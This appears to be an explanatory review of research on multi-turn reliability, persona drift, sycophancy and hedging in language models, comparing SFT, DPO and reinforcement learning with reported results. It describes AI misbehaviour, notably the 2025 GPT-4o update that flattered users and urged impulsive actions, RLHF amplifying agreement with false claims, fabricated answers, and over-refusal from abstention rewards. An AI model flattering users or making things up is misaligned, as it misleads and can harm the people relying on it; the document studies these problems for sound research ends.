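The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When a question was split across several messages, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the original question in one message. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Splitting a question across just two messages was enough to lower performance in both models they tested this way. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the rest.

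Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to separate a model's ability from its consistency. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but much less reliably. They tended to give a full answer too early, guess at the missing details, and then build on those guesses even after the user had supplied the real ones. Sampling less randomly helped little.

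Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original questions and 59% when the user revealed them in pieces. Restating all the earlier pieces in every new message raised the lower score to 65%, and restating everything in a final message raised it to 77%.

All 15 models had been through preference training, so the usual forms of it do not prevent this failure. The study doesn't show whether preference training reduced the problem or made it worse, because it did not test versions of the same models trained with SFT alone.

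In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a gap between what the user intends and how the model interprets it. They argue that the models' capability is intact, and report a method that substantially reduces the drop. This fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that the best runs stayed fairly good. If the models already have the ability, fairly light training might be enough to make them use it.

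### Learning to wait for the missing details

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried to keep a model reliable over a long conversation without preference data. They note that a model does much better when it gets the same information in one message instead of over several turns, so it can act as its own teacher. Their training has two stages.

The first is SFT on conversations in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. Until the last turn, each demonstrated reply is either a statement that more information is needed or a request for a specific detail. The final reply is a correct answer that the model itself generated when given the whole problem at once. The demonstrations vary in wording and length, because SFT on one stock phrase would teach the model little beyond that phrase.

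In the second stage, the model goes through the conversation and writes its own intermediate replies, while a frozen copy of the original model sees all the information in a single message. Training moves the model's token probabilities for the final answer towards those of the copy. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher differs from the student only in how it receives the question.

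The table shows how accurately Llama-3.1-8B solved mathematics problems that arrived in pieces.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 44.7% |
| SFT stage | 55.6% |
| SFT, then distillation with fixed intermediate replies | 60.0% |
| SFT, then distillation with the model's own replies | 71.7% |
| *Released model, all information in one message* | *71.5%* |

SFT closed about two-fifths of the gap but made the model too prone to delay answering. The largest single gain came from using the model's own intermediate replies, as the theory of compounding error would predict. Across five models from four families, the full method closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, but the smallest model scored 7.6 points lower on problems given in one message.

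The starting models were released chat models, so preference training may have contributed to their skill with single messages. But closing the gap required no further judgements about which answer was better. The test covered only one kind of difficulty, with about 100 problems and a cooperative simulated user.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, got a much worse result from SFT. They used reinforcement learning in which the model takes part in an entire simulated conversation. A program rewards a correct final answer if the user has supplied all the necessary information. In about a tenth of the conversations, the user withholds some of it, and the program rewards the model for abstaining. Training starts with short conversations and lengthens them as the model improves, because early in training the model would almost never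 earn a reward in a long one.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the table, "performance kept" is accuracy when the information comes in pieces, as a percentage of accuracy when it all comes in one message. "Correct abstentions" is how often the model recognized that it could not yet answer.

| Model and training | Performance kept | Correct abstentions |
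|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 62.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 76.4% | 67.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that supervised training is not effective for keeping models reliable over long conversations. However, their teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was itself unreliable, keeping only 56.6% of its own performance on these tasks. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence against copying this particular teacher than against copying in general. Chen, Wu and Leskovec avoided this problem by taking final answers from single-message versions of the problems.

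The reward for abstaining also has to be rare. When Li and colleagues used it in half the conversations, a smaller Qwen model abstained correctly 93% of the time but kept only 27% of its performance, because it had learned to abstain from almost everything, the conversational version of over-refusal. *ICPO* (2026) adapts reinforcement learning with checked answers to ambiguous instructions and reports an average improvement of 75% in multi-turn conversation.

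### Does it help to show the model its mistakes?

DPO is supposed to improve on SFT by also learning from a bad answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with multi-turn problems in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They first looked for the cause of errors on problems that a model could usually solve when it had all the information at once. Using GPT-4o, they traced 70% to 90% of the failures to something the model had written earlier in the conversation. The models stuck to their previous reasoning about as closely when it was wrong as when it was right.

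For SFT, Chen, Zhang and colleagues took conversations that had gone wrong and added a correct final answer for the model to copy. For DPO, they labeled that answer as preferred and the model's own wrong answer as rejected. They also tried reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a program to check the answers.

Their own method, RLSTA, adds a second reward to GRPO. This reward measures the per-token probability that the original model would give the conversation's final answer if it had seen all the information in one message. An answer that follows from an earlier mistake gets a low score, because nothing in the single message would lead to it.

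The figures below are average accuracy over three tests. In one mathematics test and one code test, the user adds information step by step. In the other mathematics test, the user starts with wrong values and corrects them. All training used mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 54.0% | 65.2% | 39.8% |
| SFT | 42.7% | 58.1% | 69.3% | 42.1% |
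| DPO | 43.9% | 48.9% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 65.9% | 73.1% | 47.3% |
| RLSTA | 57.2% | 67.6% | 78.4% | 49.8% |

DPO did worse than SFT on three of the four models and left two of them worse than before training. It did worst when users corrected themselves, lowering every model's accuracy on that test, including Llama's from 59% to 37%. SFT also lowered accuracy on that test for three of the four models.

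These pairs came from a correctness check, not from people judging the quality of the answers. The result is therefore evidence against the simple claim that negative signal helps, and weaker evidence about human preferences. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, but it samples new ones as the model changes, and it improved results on this test for all four models. RLSTA still worked well without the program that checks answers, so its gains did not depend on known solutions.

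### The same conversations with SFT and DPO

In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on ordinary chat, where no program can check the answer. They put up to seven related exchanges before a single prompt. The prompt still makes sense by itself, so a model should answer it at least as well as it would without the earlier exchanges. GPT-4.1 judged each model's answer at the end of the conversation against the same model's answer to the prompt alone. A win rate below 50% means the conversation made the answers worse. GPT-5 Chat scored 40%, so the problem is not limited to small open models.

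Graf and colleagues then trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B in several ways. The new SFT data consisted of conversations with answers by GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B. For DPO, they used a strong model's answer as the preferred one and a weak model's as the rejected one, without having a judge evaluate either. The second column of figures compares each model against a fixed set of answers that GPT-4 gave to the single prompts. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

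| Training | Wins against own single-prompt answers | Wins against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.1% | 10.0% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| SFT plus 10,000 conversations | 42.9% | 24.1% | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| DPO without conversations | 35.0% | 37.4% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| DPO with 10,000 conversations | 41.2% | 39.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% |
| DPO with 20,000 conversations | 44.2% | 43.4% | 82.8% | 68.0% |

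By the first measure, adding conversations to SFT helped more than adding a DPO stage without them. The best SFT and DPO scores were within about a point of each other. DPO gave much better answers overall, but most of that advantage appeared even without multi-turn data, so it came from general answer quality.

SFT on the conversations lowered scores on IFEval and MMLU, while DPO largely preserved them. Graf and colleagues suggest that SFT is more sensitive to the quality of the model that wrote the data. The data mix may also matter. They continued SFT on only the new conversations, but for DPO they added conversations to Olmo's full set of preference pairs, where 10,000 conversations made up less than 5% of the total. Training only on chat may weaken a model's other skills regardless of the loss function.

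### Judging the whole conversation

Standard preference data compares single answers, which can be misleading in a conversation. A rater who sees a direct answer next to a clarifying question may prefer the direct answer, even if the question would have led to a better result three turns later. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore collected preferences between complete conversations.

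They built a simulation in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who learns best in a particular way, such as through class discussion. Google's Gemini wrote the original conversations, and they used SFT on these to train two smaller T5 models to play the teacher and student. Gemini Ultra then judged which of two complete lessons was better, and they trained the teacher model on those judgements.

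The researchers compared SFT, RLHF on preferences between single turns, RLHF on whole conversations, and their own method, MTPO. MTPO repeatedly compares the current teacher's lessons with one another instead of learning a fixed score. The goal is a teacher that no alternative would beat more than half the time. The table gives the results for a variant of MTPO, as judged by Gemini Ultra.

| Comparison | 770M-parameter teacher | 3B-parameter teacher |
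|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF beats SFT | 79% | 71% |
| Whole-conversation RLHF beats SFT | 84% | 90% |
| Whole-conversation RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO beats single-turn RLHF | 72% | 95% |

These are large differences, but the SFT model was trained on poor lessons. To vary the data, the prompt for writing the lessons gave the teacher only a small chance of success. In one published example, the student asks for a discussion and the teacher replies, "Class discussions are a waste of time". SFT trained the model to imitate teachers like this one, while the preference stages rewarded it for being unlike them. A fairer test would have included SFT on only the lessons that Gemini Ultra ranked highest.

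The comparison between single-turn and whole-conversation preferences is more informative because both methods started from the same SFT model. It suggests that if developers use preferences for conversation, they should collect them at the end of the conversation. But the experiment used small models, a simulated student, and the same judge for training and testing.

In a second simulation, a car dealer tries to get a high price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 when it learned only which of two sales had gone better. Comparisons can therefore work nearly as well as scores, but preferences may add nothing when developers can measure the outcome directly.

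### Drifting out of character

An assistant can stay on task while its manner changes over a long conversation. The simplest explanation is that the opening instruction becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews this idea, called attention decay, and evidence that models of several designs follow instructions less well as conversations lengthen. Some eventually return to their default behaviour.

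*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. If the experiment used the released chat model, this result is hard to reconcile with Meta's report that ghost attention kept the model following instructions for over 20 turns. However, a conversation between two copies of a model may be a harder test than one with a user who stays on the subject, and Meta's instructions covered only a few types of constraint.

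How far a model drifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures drift along a direction in a model's internal states that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. GPT-5 played the user and Qwen 3 32B played the assistant in 100 conversations on each type of subject, each up to 15 turns long. Qwen stayed close to its usual character when it helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in philosophical conversations about AI self-awareness and in therapy-like ones where the user was working through emotional problems.

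None of these simulated users was trying to jailbreak the model. The result matters for safety because people in distress may have long conversations of this kind, and tests with single harmful requests would not reveal the change. However, the measurement was of a shift in internal states, not of how often the model gives harmful answers.

Models can drift during coding too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in much longer sessions, in which a model works on software as an agent. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed over as many as 1,500 steps. Drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Neither the model family nor the use of reasoning predicted how much a model drifted.

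In these sessions, software often saves space by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, but this did not reliably reset the drift. A single reminder of the assistant's role had some effect on every model and largely restored the assistant's usual manner. Ghost attention teaches a model to do something similar for itself. The reminder's effect suggests that drifting models can still behave as they did originally but stop doing so, much as models that lose track of a task can still solve it.

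These measurements describe finished models and don't compare versions with and without preference training. They show that drift persists after modern post-training, but not which stage causes it.

### Why preferences can reward agreement

Giving way to a user who is wrong is a form of sycophancy, and preference training may make it worse. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. With the other features held equal, people tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's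 beliefs.

RLHF can turn a slight tendency of this kind into a strong one. Suppose an SFT model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. If the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The model would then agree about 40% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

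If the reward model scored corrections higher by the same half point, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the rate of agreement would fall below 0.2%. Whether agreement rises or falls depends entirely on which answers the reward model has learned to score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

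Later evidence suggests that the human bias toward agreement is smaller and more uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) evaluates three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied. The widest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and rewarding agreement in those cases is not a fault in the data.

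However, deleting the sycophantic examples may not solve the problem. Sycophantic agreement more than doubled when Olmo 3 7B went through DPO, yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found almost no sign of it in the preference pairs. About 6% of winning answers agreed with the user, a slightly smaller share than among the losing answers. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time. The training signal for sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over many pairs. Its strength depends on which models wrote the winning and losing answers. Those answers may differ in many small ways that no filter for agreement would detect.

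### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

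Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Combined with other changes, this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI went ahead even though expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, unlike the comparisons that normally train a reward model, but it shares their weakness because users give it on the spot and may like an answer that harms them later. The account doesn't support a simple claim that reward models cause sycophancy, though, since another reward had been restraining it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its core training techniques and system prompts and to add guardrails to increase honesty.

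### Holding firm without ignoring corrections

In a long conversation, a sycophantic model faces the same pressure repeatedly. If it has a 10% chance of giving in each time the user insists, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 41% chance of giving in at least once in five attempts. The attempts probably aren't independent, though. A model that tends to repeat its earlier reasoning might become harder to persuade after defending a correct answer, and harder to correct after giving one up.

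Training a model never to change its answer would stop it from giving way, but it would also make the model ignore users who are right. This risk is real: in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' correction test, DPO made all four models worse at taking in corrected values. A model needs examples where the user is right and examples where the user is wrong. For factual claims, developers can often supply both by SFT because they know in advance whether the user is right. On matters of judgement, they may have no label for this.

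The multi-turn methods that worked best in these experiments did not include training against a user who insists on something false. Chen, Wu and Leskovec came closest, with a small test in which a simulated user stated false values and later corrected them. Their trained Llama model stayed about as accurate as it was with a cooperative user, but the last value the user gave was always correct. A test of resistance to pressure would need a user who first gives the correct value and then keeps insisting on a wrong one.

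## Can example answers teach a model to hedge when it is unsure?

A developer needs to know both the truth about a claim and what the model knows to write a good example of hedging, but needs only the truth to write a dialogue in which a user insists on a false claim. Schulman and Goldberg argued in 2023 that the people who write demonstrations don't know what the model knows, so SFT trains models to make things up.

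Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. He thought SFT was very effective when the prompt contains the answer, as when a user asks for a summary of a document.

### One question, two models

According to The Decoder, Schulman used the example question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" The answer is *Solo*. Suppose a contractor writes that answer and developers train two models on it, one with text about the film in its pretraining data and one without.

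The first model learns to give an answer it already has, as the developers intend. The second model learned nothing in pretraining that connects the question to the answer. It may memorize this one pair, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn to produce a plausible title whenever someone asks for one. SFT is supposed to generalize, so when it works well here, the model makes up more answers.

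If the contractor writes "I don't know" instead, the two models swap places.

| Demonstration | Model that knows the film | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | Learns to use its knowledge | Learns to guess |
| "I don't know" | Learns to withhold its knowledge | Learns to admit ignorance |

Checking the contractor's facts doesn't solve the problem, because "Solo" is the correct answer whichever model trains on it.

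Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) made a more general version of this argument. When a demonstrator acts on information that the model lacks, the model's best imitation is to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_h P(\text{answer} \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $h$ is one possibility for the missing information, and $P(h)$ is the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives *Solo* a 40% chance and two invented titles 30% each, it will answer *Solo* 40% of the time and each invented title 30% of the time, always without hedging. Those probabilities may reflect its knowledge quite well, but the user sees only one title.

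Training a student model on a stronger teacher's answers has the same problem, even if the teacher hedges well, because the hedges reflect what the teacher knows rather than what the student knows. The student learns to guess when the teacher knows an answer that it doesn't, and to withhold an answer it may know when the teacher admits ignorance. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would make things up more often. Some teachers, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, also rarely hedge, so their students have few hedges to copy.

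Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, and made-up answers usually score badly. Goldberg concluded that a model needs reinforcement learning to answer truthfully from memory. He also noted that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so he suggested starting with some supervised examples. The score only has to reflect whether the answer is true, so it can come from an answer key instead of preferences.

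### What new facts do to a model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the premise in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?"

First they estimated what the model already knew. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its top answer and 16 random samples. They classified a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model had to answer these from what it had learned in pretraining, so a fall in accuracy meant it had become worse at using that knowledge.

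The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Until then the unknown facts did almost no harm, but with longer training they lowered accuracy. The table shows this for training sets made up of a single type of fact. Its last two columns cover test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly.

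| Base model's top answer to the training questions | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never correct, even in random samples | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model failed more than four in ten of the questions it had reliably answered before.

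Across all the mixtures, a straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, where the coefficient on $u$ was smaller, at 3.0. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming founders.

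A commenter on Goldberg's post had objected that if training adjusts all of a model's weights, the model should simply learn the new facts. PaLM 2-S eventually learned them, but its accuracy fell as it learned them.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning to give answers without any basis in its knowledge. Another possible explanation is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, as evidence in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests. The model might then wrongly answer "Solo" to a question about some other film without having learned a general habit of guessing. The weaker effect on new kinds of question is compatible with both explanations being partly true.

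The experiment used one model and short answers, but it suggests two simple precautions that don't need preference data: stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta followed similar reasoning with Llama 3 and matched its fine-tuning examples to what the model knew from pretraining.

Longer answers seem to carry the same risk. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues found that SFT on more factual answers does not necessarily make a model more factual. In one comparison, a model fine-tuned on answers written using retrieved documents was less factual than one fine-tuned on answers that a pretrained model wrote without them. They also found that the reinforcement-learning stage of standard alignment can encourage false claims, so adding preference training to SFT doesn't automatically remove the problem.

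### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model learns one "blind guess" during fine-tuning for all unfamiliar questions, and falls back on it later when it doesn't recognize a question. The blind guess that minimizes the SFT loss is the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar training examples.

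They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. On the unfamiliar questions in the second set, a model that assigns probability 1/2 each to B and C has an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for one that spreads probability evenly over all four options. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the second set moved towards B and C, while those of the model trained on the first set moved towards an even spread over the four options.

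The next experiment bears more directly on hedging. Kang and colleagues trained three versions of the model on trivia questions:

- **True answers only:** on unfamiliar questions, this version gave more and more wrong answers.
- **"I don't know" on unfamiliar questions:** this version said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" on random questions, equally often:** this version also said "I don't know", but about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

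The last two versions were trained on the same number of hedges, so the difference between them comes from where the hedges were placed. A contractor who doesn't know what the model knows would place hedges almost at random, much as in the random version. But the version with well-placed hedges used only SFT, which contradicts Goldberg's conclusion that reinforcement learning is necessary.

Reinforcement learning was not enough by itself either. The model guessed when it received +2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", but it abstained on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" earned zero.

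"I don't know" is a poor substitute for a longer answer when the model may know part of it. A good biography of a little-known person includes the details the model knows and leaves out the rest, but such demonstrations are expensive to write. For longer answers, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on an automatic fact-checker's scores. The table gives the average share of facts that were true.

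| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

A reward model can have the same fault as SFT. When it is trained on a stronger model's answers, the training data gives high scores to claims it can't verify, so it learns to overrate unfamiliar claims. The fact-checker's scores were not preferences. The SFT model was also trained on ordinary reference texts, so this comparison doesn't show how well SFT would do on texts matched to the model's knowledge.

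### Examples built from the model's own knowledge

The main reply to Schulman and Goldberg is that developers can measure what a model knows before they write the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version. They took a training set that was half unknown facts and changed the answers to those facts to "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, with training stopped early, the results work out as follows:

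| Training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The change removed about 35 wrong answers but also seven correct ones. It also made the model less sensitive to long training. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was still 62%.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed a fuller method:

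1. Put every training question to the base model and compare its answer with the correct one.
2. Sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Follow each correct answer with a question about whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" for the first group or "I am unsure" for the second.
4. Fine-tune the model on all of this with the ordinary SFT loss.

A model that had no knowledge of the film would train on the answer "Solo" followed by "I am unsure". It still learns to give a title it doesn't know, but also to say that it is unsure. At test time, the model answers first and is then asked whether it is sure, using the same question as in training.

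Zhang, Diao and colleagues checked whether this carries over to new topics by training models on half the subjects in two collections of questions and testing them on the other half. The scores below, out of 100, are higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

| Base model | ParaRel, ordinary SFT | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary SFT | MMLU, R-Tuning |
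|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that generalizes to other tasks. These scores support that claim only for the largest model, and R-Tuning's advantage on ParaRel at that size is partly due to ordinary SFT doing worse with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Models trained on five datasets at once gave better evidence, because R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT on a sixth dataset that they had not seen.

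R-Tuning did best on questions with no answer, such as those about invented concepts. R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of these, while models with ordinary SFT refused 1% to 35%. But refusal was the right response to every question in those tests, so the tests can't measure whether the models also refused too much.

A variant of the method needs no answer key. It asks the base model each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. On new ParaRel subjects, the variant beat the original method with all three models, but on new MMLU subjects it did worse with two of them.

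All these models had only been pretrained beforehand, so earlier preference training can't explain the results, though it might in many of the safety experiments. But examples that suit one model may be wrong for the next, so developers have to measure again each time they change the base model.

### Stating a degree of confidence

"Sure" and "unsure" are too crude to show how confident a model is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer, such as "61%" or "medium". They used arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities there differ so much from people's that copying human doubts would not work.

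In one experiment, researchers grouped addition and subtraction problems into types by features such as the number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 problems of each type. The share it got right became the confidence label for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of one type of subtraction problem, all 100 of its answers were labeled "30%", whether right or wrong. SFT on about 10,000 examples then taught GPT-3 to predict the label.

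The labels describe types of problem rather than individual problems. Lin, Hilton and Evans note that the method might therefore assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

The trained model was tested on two new kinds of problem and compared with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 16 percentage points for the model and 31 for the baseline. On multiplication and division, the gap was 19 points for the model and 8.5 for the baseline, though the two scored about the same on a second measure, based on squared error.

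The skill transferred in one case and was no better than a constant in the other. The model had trained on problems it usually got wrong, and it was also too cautious on the questions with several correct answers, which it usually got right. It had apparently learned to state only percentages that appeared in training. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 10,000, which suggests GPT-3 already had some information about its own reliability and mainly needed to learn how to report it.

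Hedging in ordinary sentences may be harder to teach. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 to add a hedging phrase when its top answer had a low probability. The model was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't, too small a difference for the hedge to be much use as a warning. When it was trained to add phrases of certainty instead, it was right 79% of the time with or without them.

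Later work has used finer scales. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses 16 expressions, from "certain" through "chances are about even" to "impossible". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to write answers to each question at five levels, from high confidence to declining to reply, and people to annotate them. These scales let a model express more degrees of confidence, but developers still have to find out which level matches the model's knowledge.

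### InstructGPT and made-up facts

Another reader of Goldberg's post raised an awkward result from OpenAI. If SFT teaches models to make things up and RLHF corrects it, the SFT version of InstructGPT should invent more than the RLHF version. OpenAI found the opposite. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, gave results for the share of outputs with made-up information:

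| Model | Outputs with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT (RLHF) | 17.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues give a slightly higher figure for InstructGPT, 21%. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT models.

OpenAI combined the results for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A third reader, going by graphs in the paper's appendix, replied that SFT was ahead only at the largest size, and only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with the combined figures. If the three sizes counted equally and SFT was no better at the two smaller ones, its lead at the largest would have to be at least 28 points.

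More importantly, the test covered tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain nothing that isn't in the input. Goldberg expected SFT to do well on these tasks because the model doesn't need to know anything beyond the input. The result refutes a broad claim that SFT makes models invent things, but it provides little evidence about questions that models must answer from memory.

Ouyang and colleagues did test answers from memory with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the share of answers that were both true and informative. Unlike plain RLHF, InstructGPT's training also mixed in some pretraining text.

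| Parameters | SFT | Plain RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

Here RLHF was ahead at every model size, though only barely for the smallest InstructGPT model. The RLHF models had also trained on more prompts and on their own answers, so their lead isn't necessarily due to the preference data.

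A further test used a prompt instructing the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The share of the largest SFT model's answers that were true rose from 52% to 85%, but only 21% were both true and informative. About 65% of its replies were therefore true but uninformative, compared with 36% for plain RLHF, which was truthful 94% of the time. The SFT model could hold back when instructed, but it did so on too many questions, much as Schulman's distinction between a behaviour and its boundary would predict. However, the same instruction lowered InstructGPT's truthfulness to 61%, which complicates this account.

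RLHF did not reliably teach models when to hedge either. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that "there is no way to accurately predict" the outcome and listed the factors involved.

### When a claim is borderline

All of these methods work best when a question has a settled answer that the model has either learned or not learned. Many questions don't fit that description, for two reasons.

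Even when a question has a settled answer, a model may have learned it only partly and give it on some attempts but not others. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, PaLM 2-S sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. R-Tuning would label this question "sure" or "unsure" based on whether a single attempt was correct. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" could also waste a useful example. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on partly learned facts instead of well-learned ones raised accuracy on other partly learned facts from 60% to 70%, with almost no loss on well-learned ones. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only wholly unfamiliar examples, and they leave partly learned ones as an open question.

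In other cases the evidence is mixed. Suppose six trials found that a supplement improves memory and five found no effect. The right answer is that the trials disagree, regardless of what information the model has. A contractor can look up the trials and write a well-hedged demonstration, so it matters less that the contractor can't tell what information the model has. It still matters, because a model with no information about the trials may learn to say "studies disagree" about health questions in general, including whether smoking causes lung cancer.

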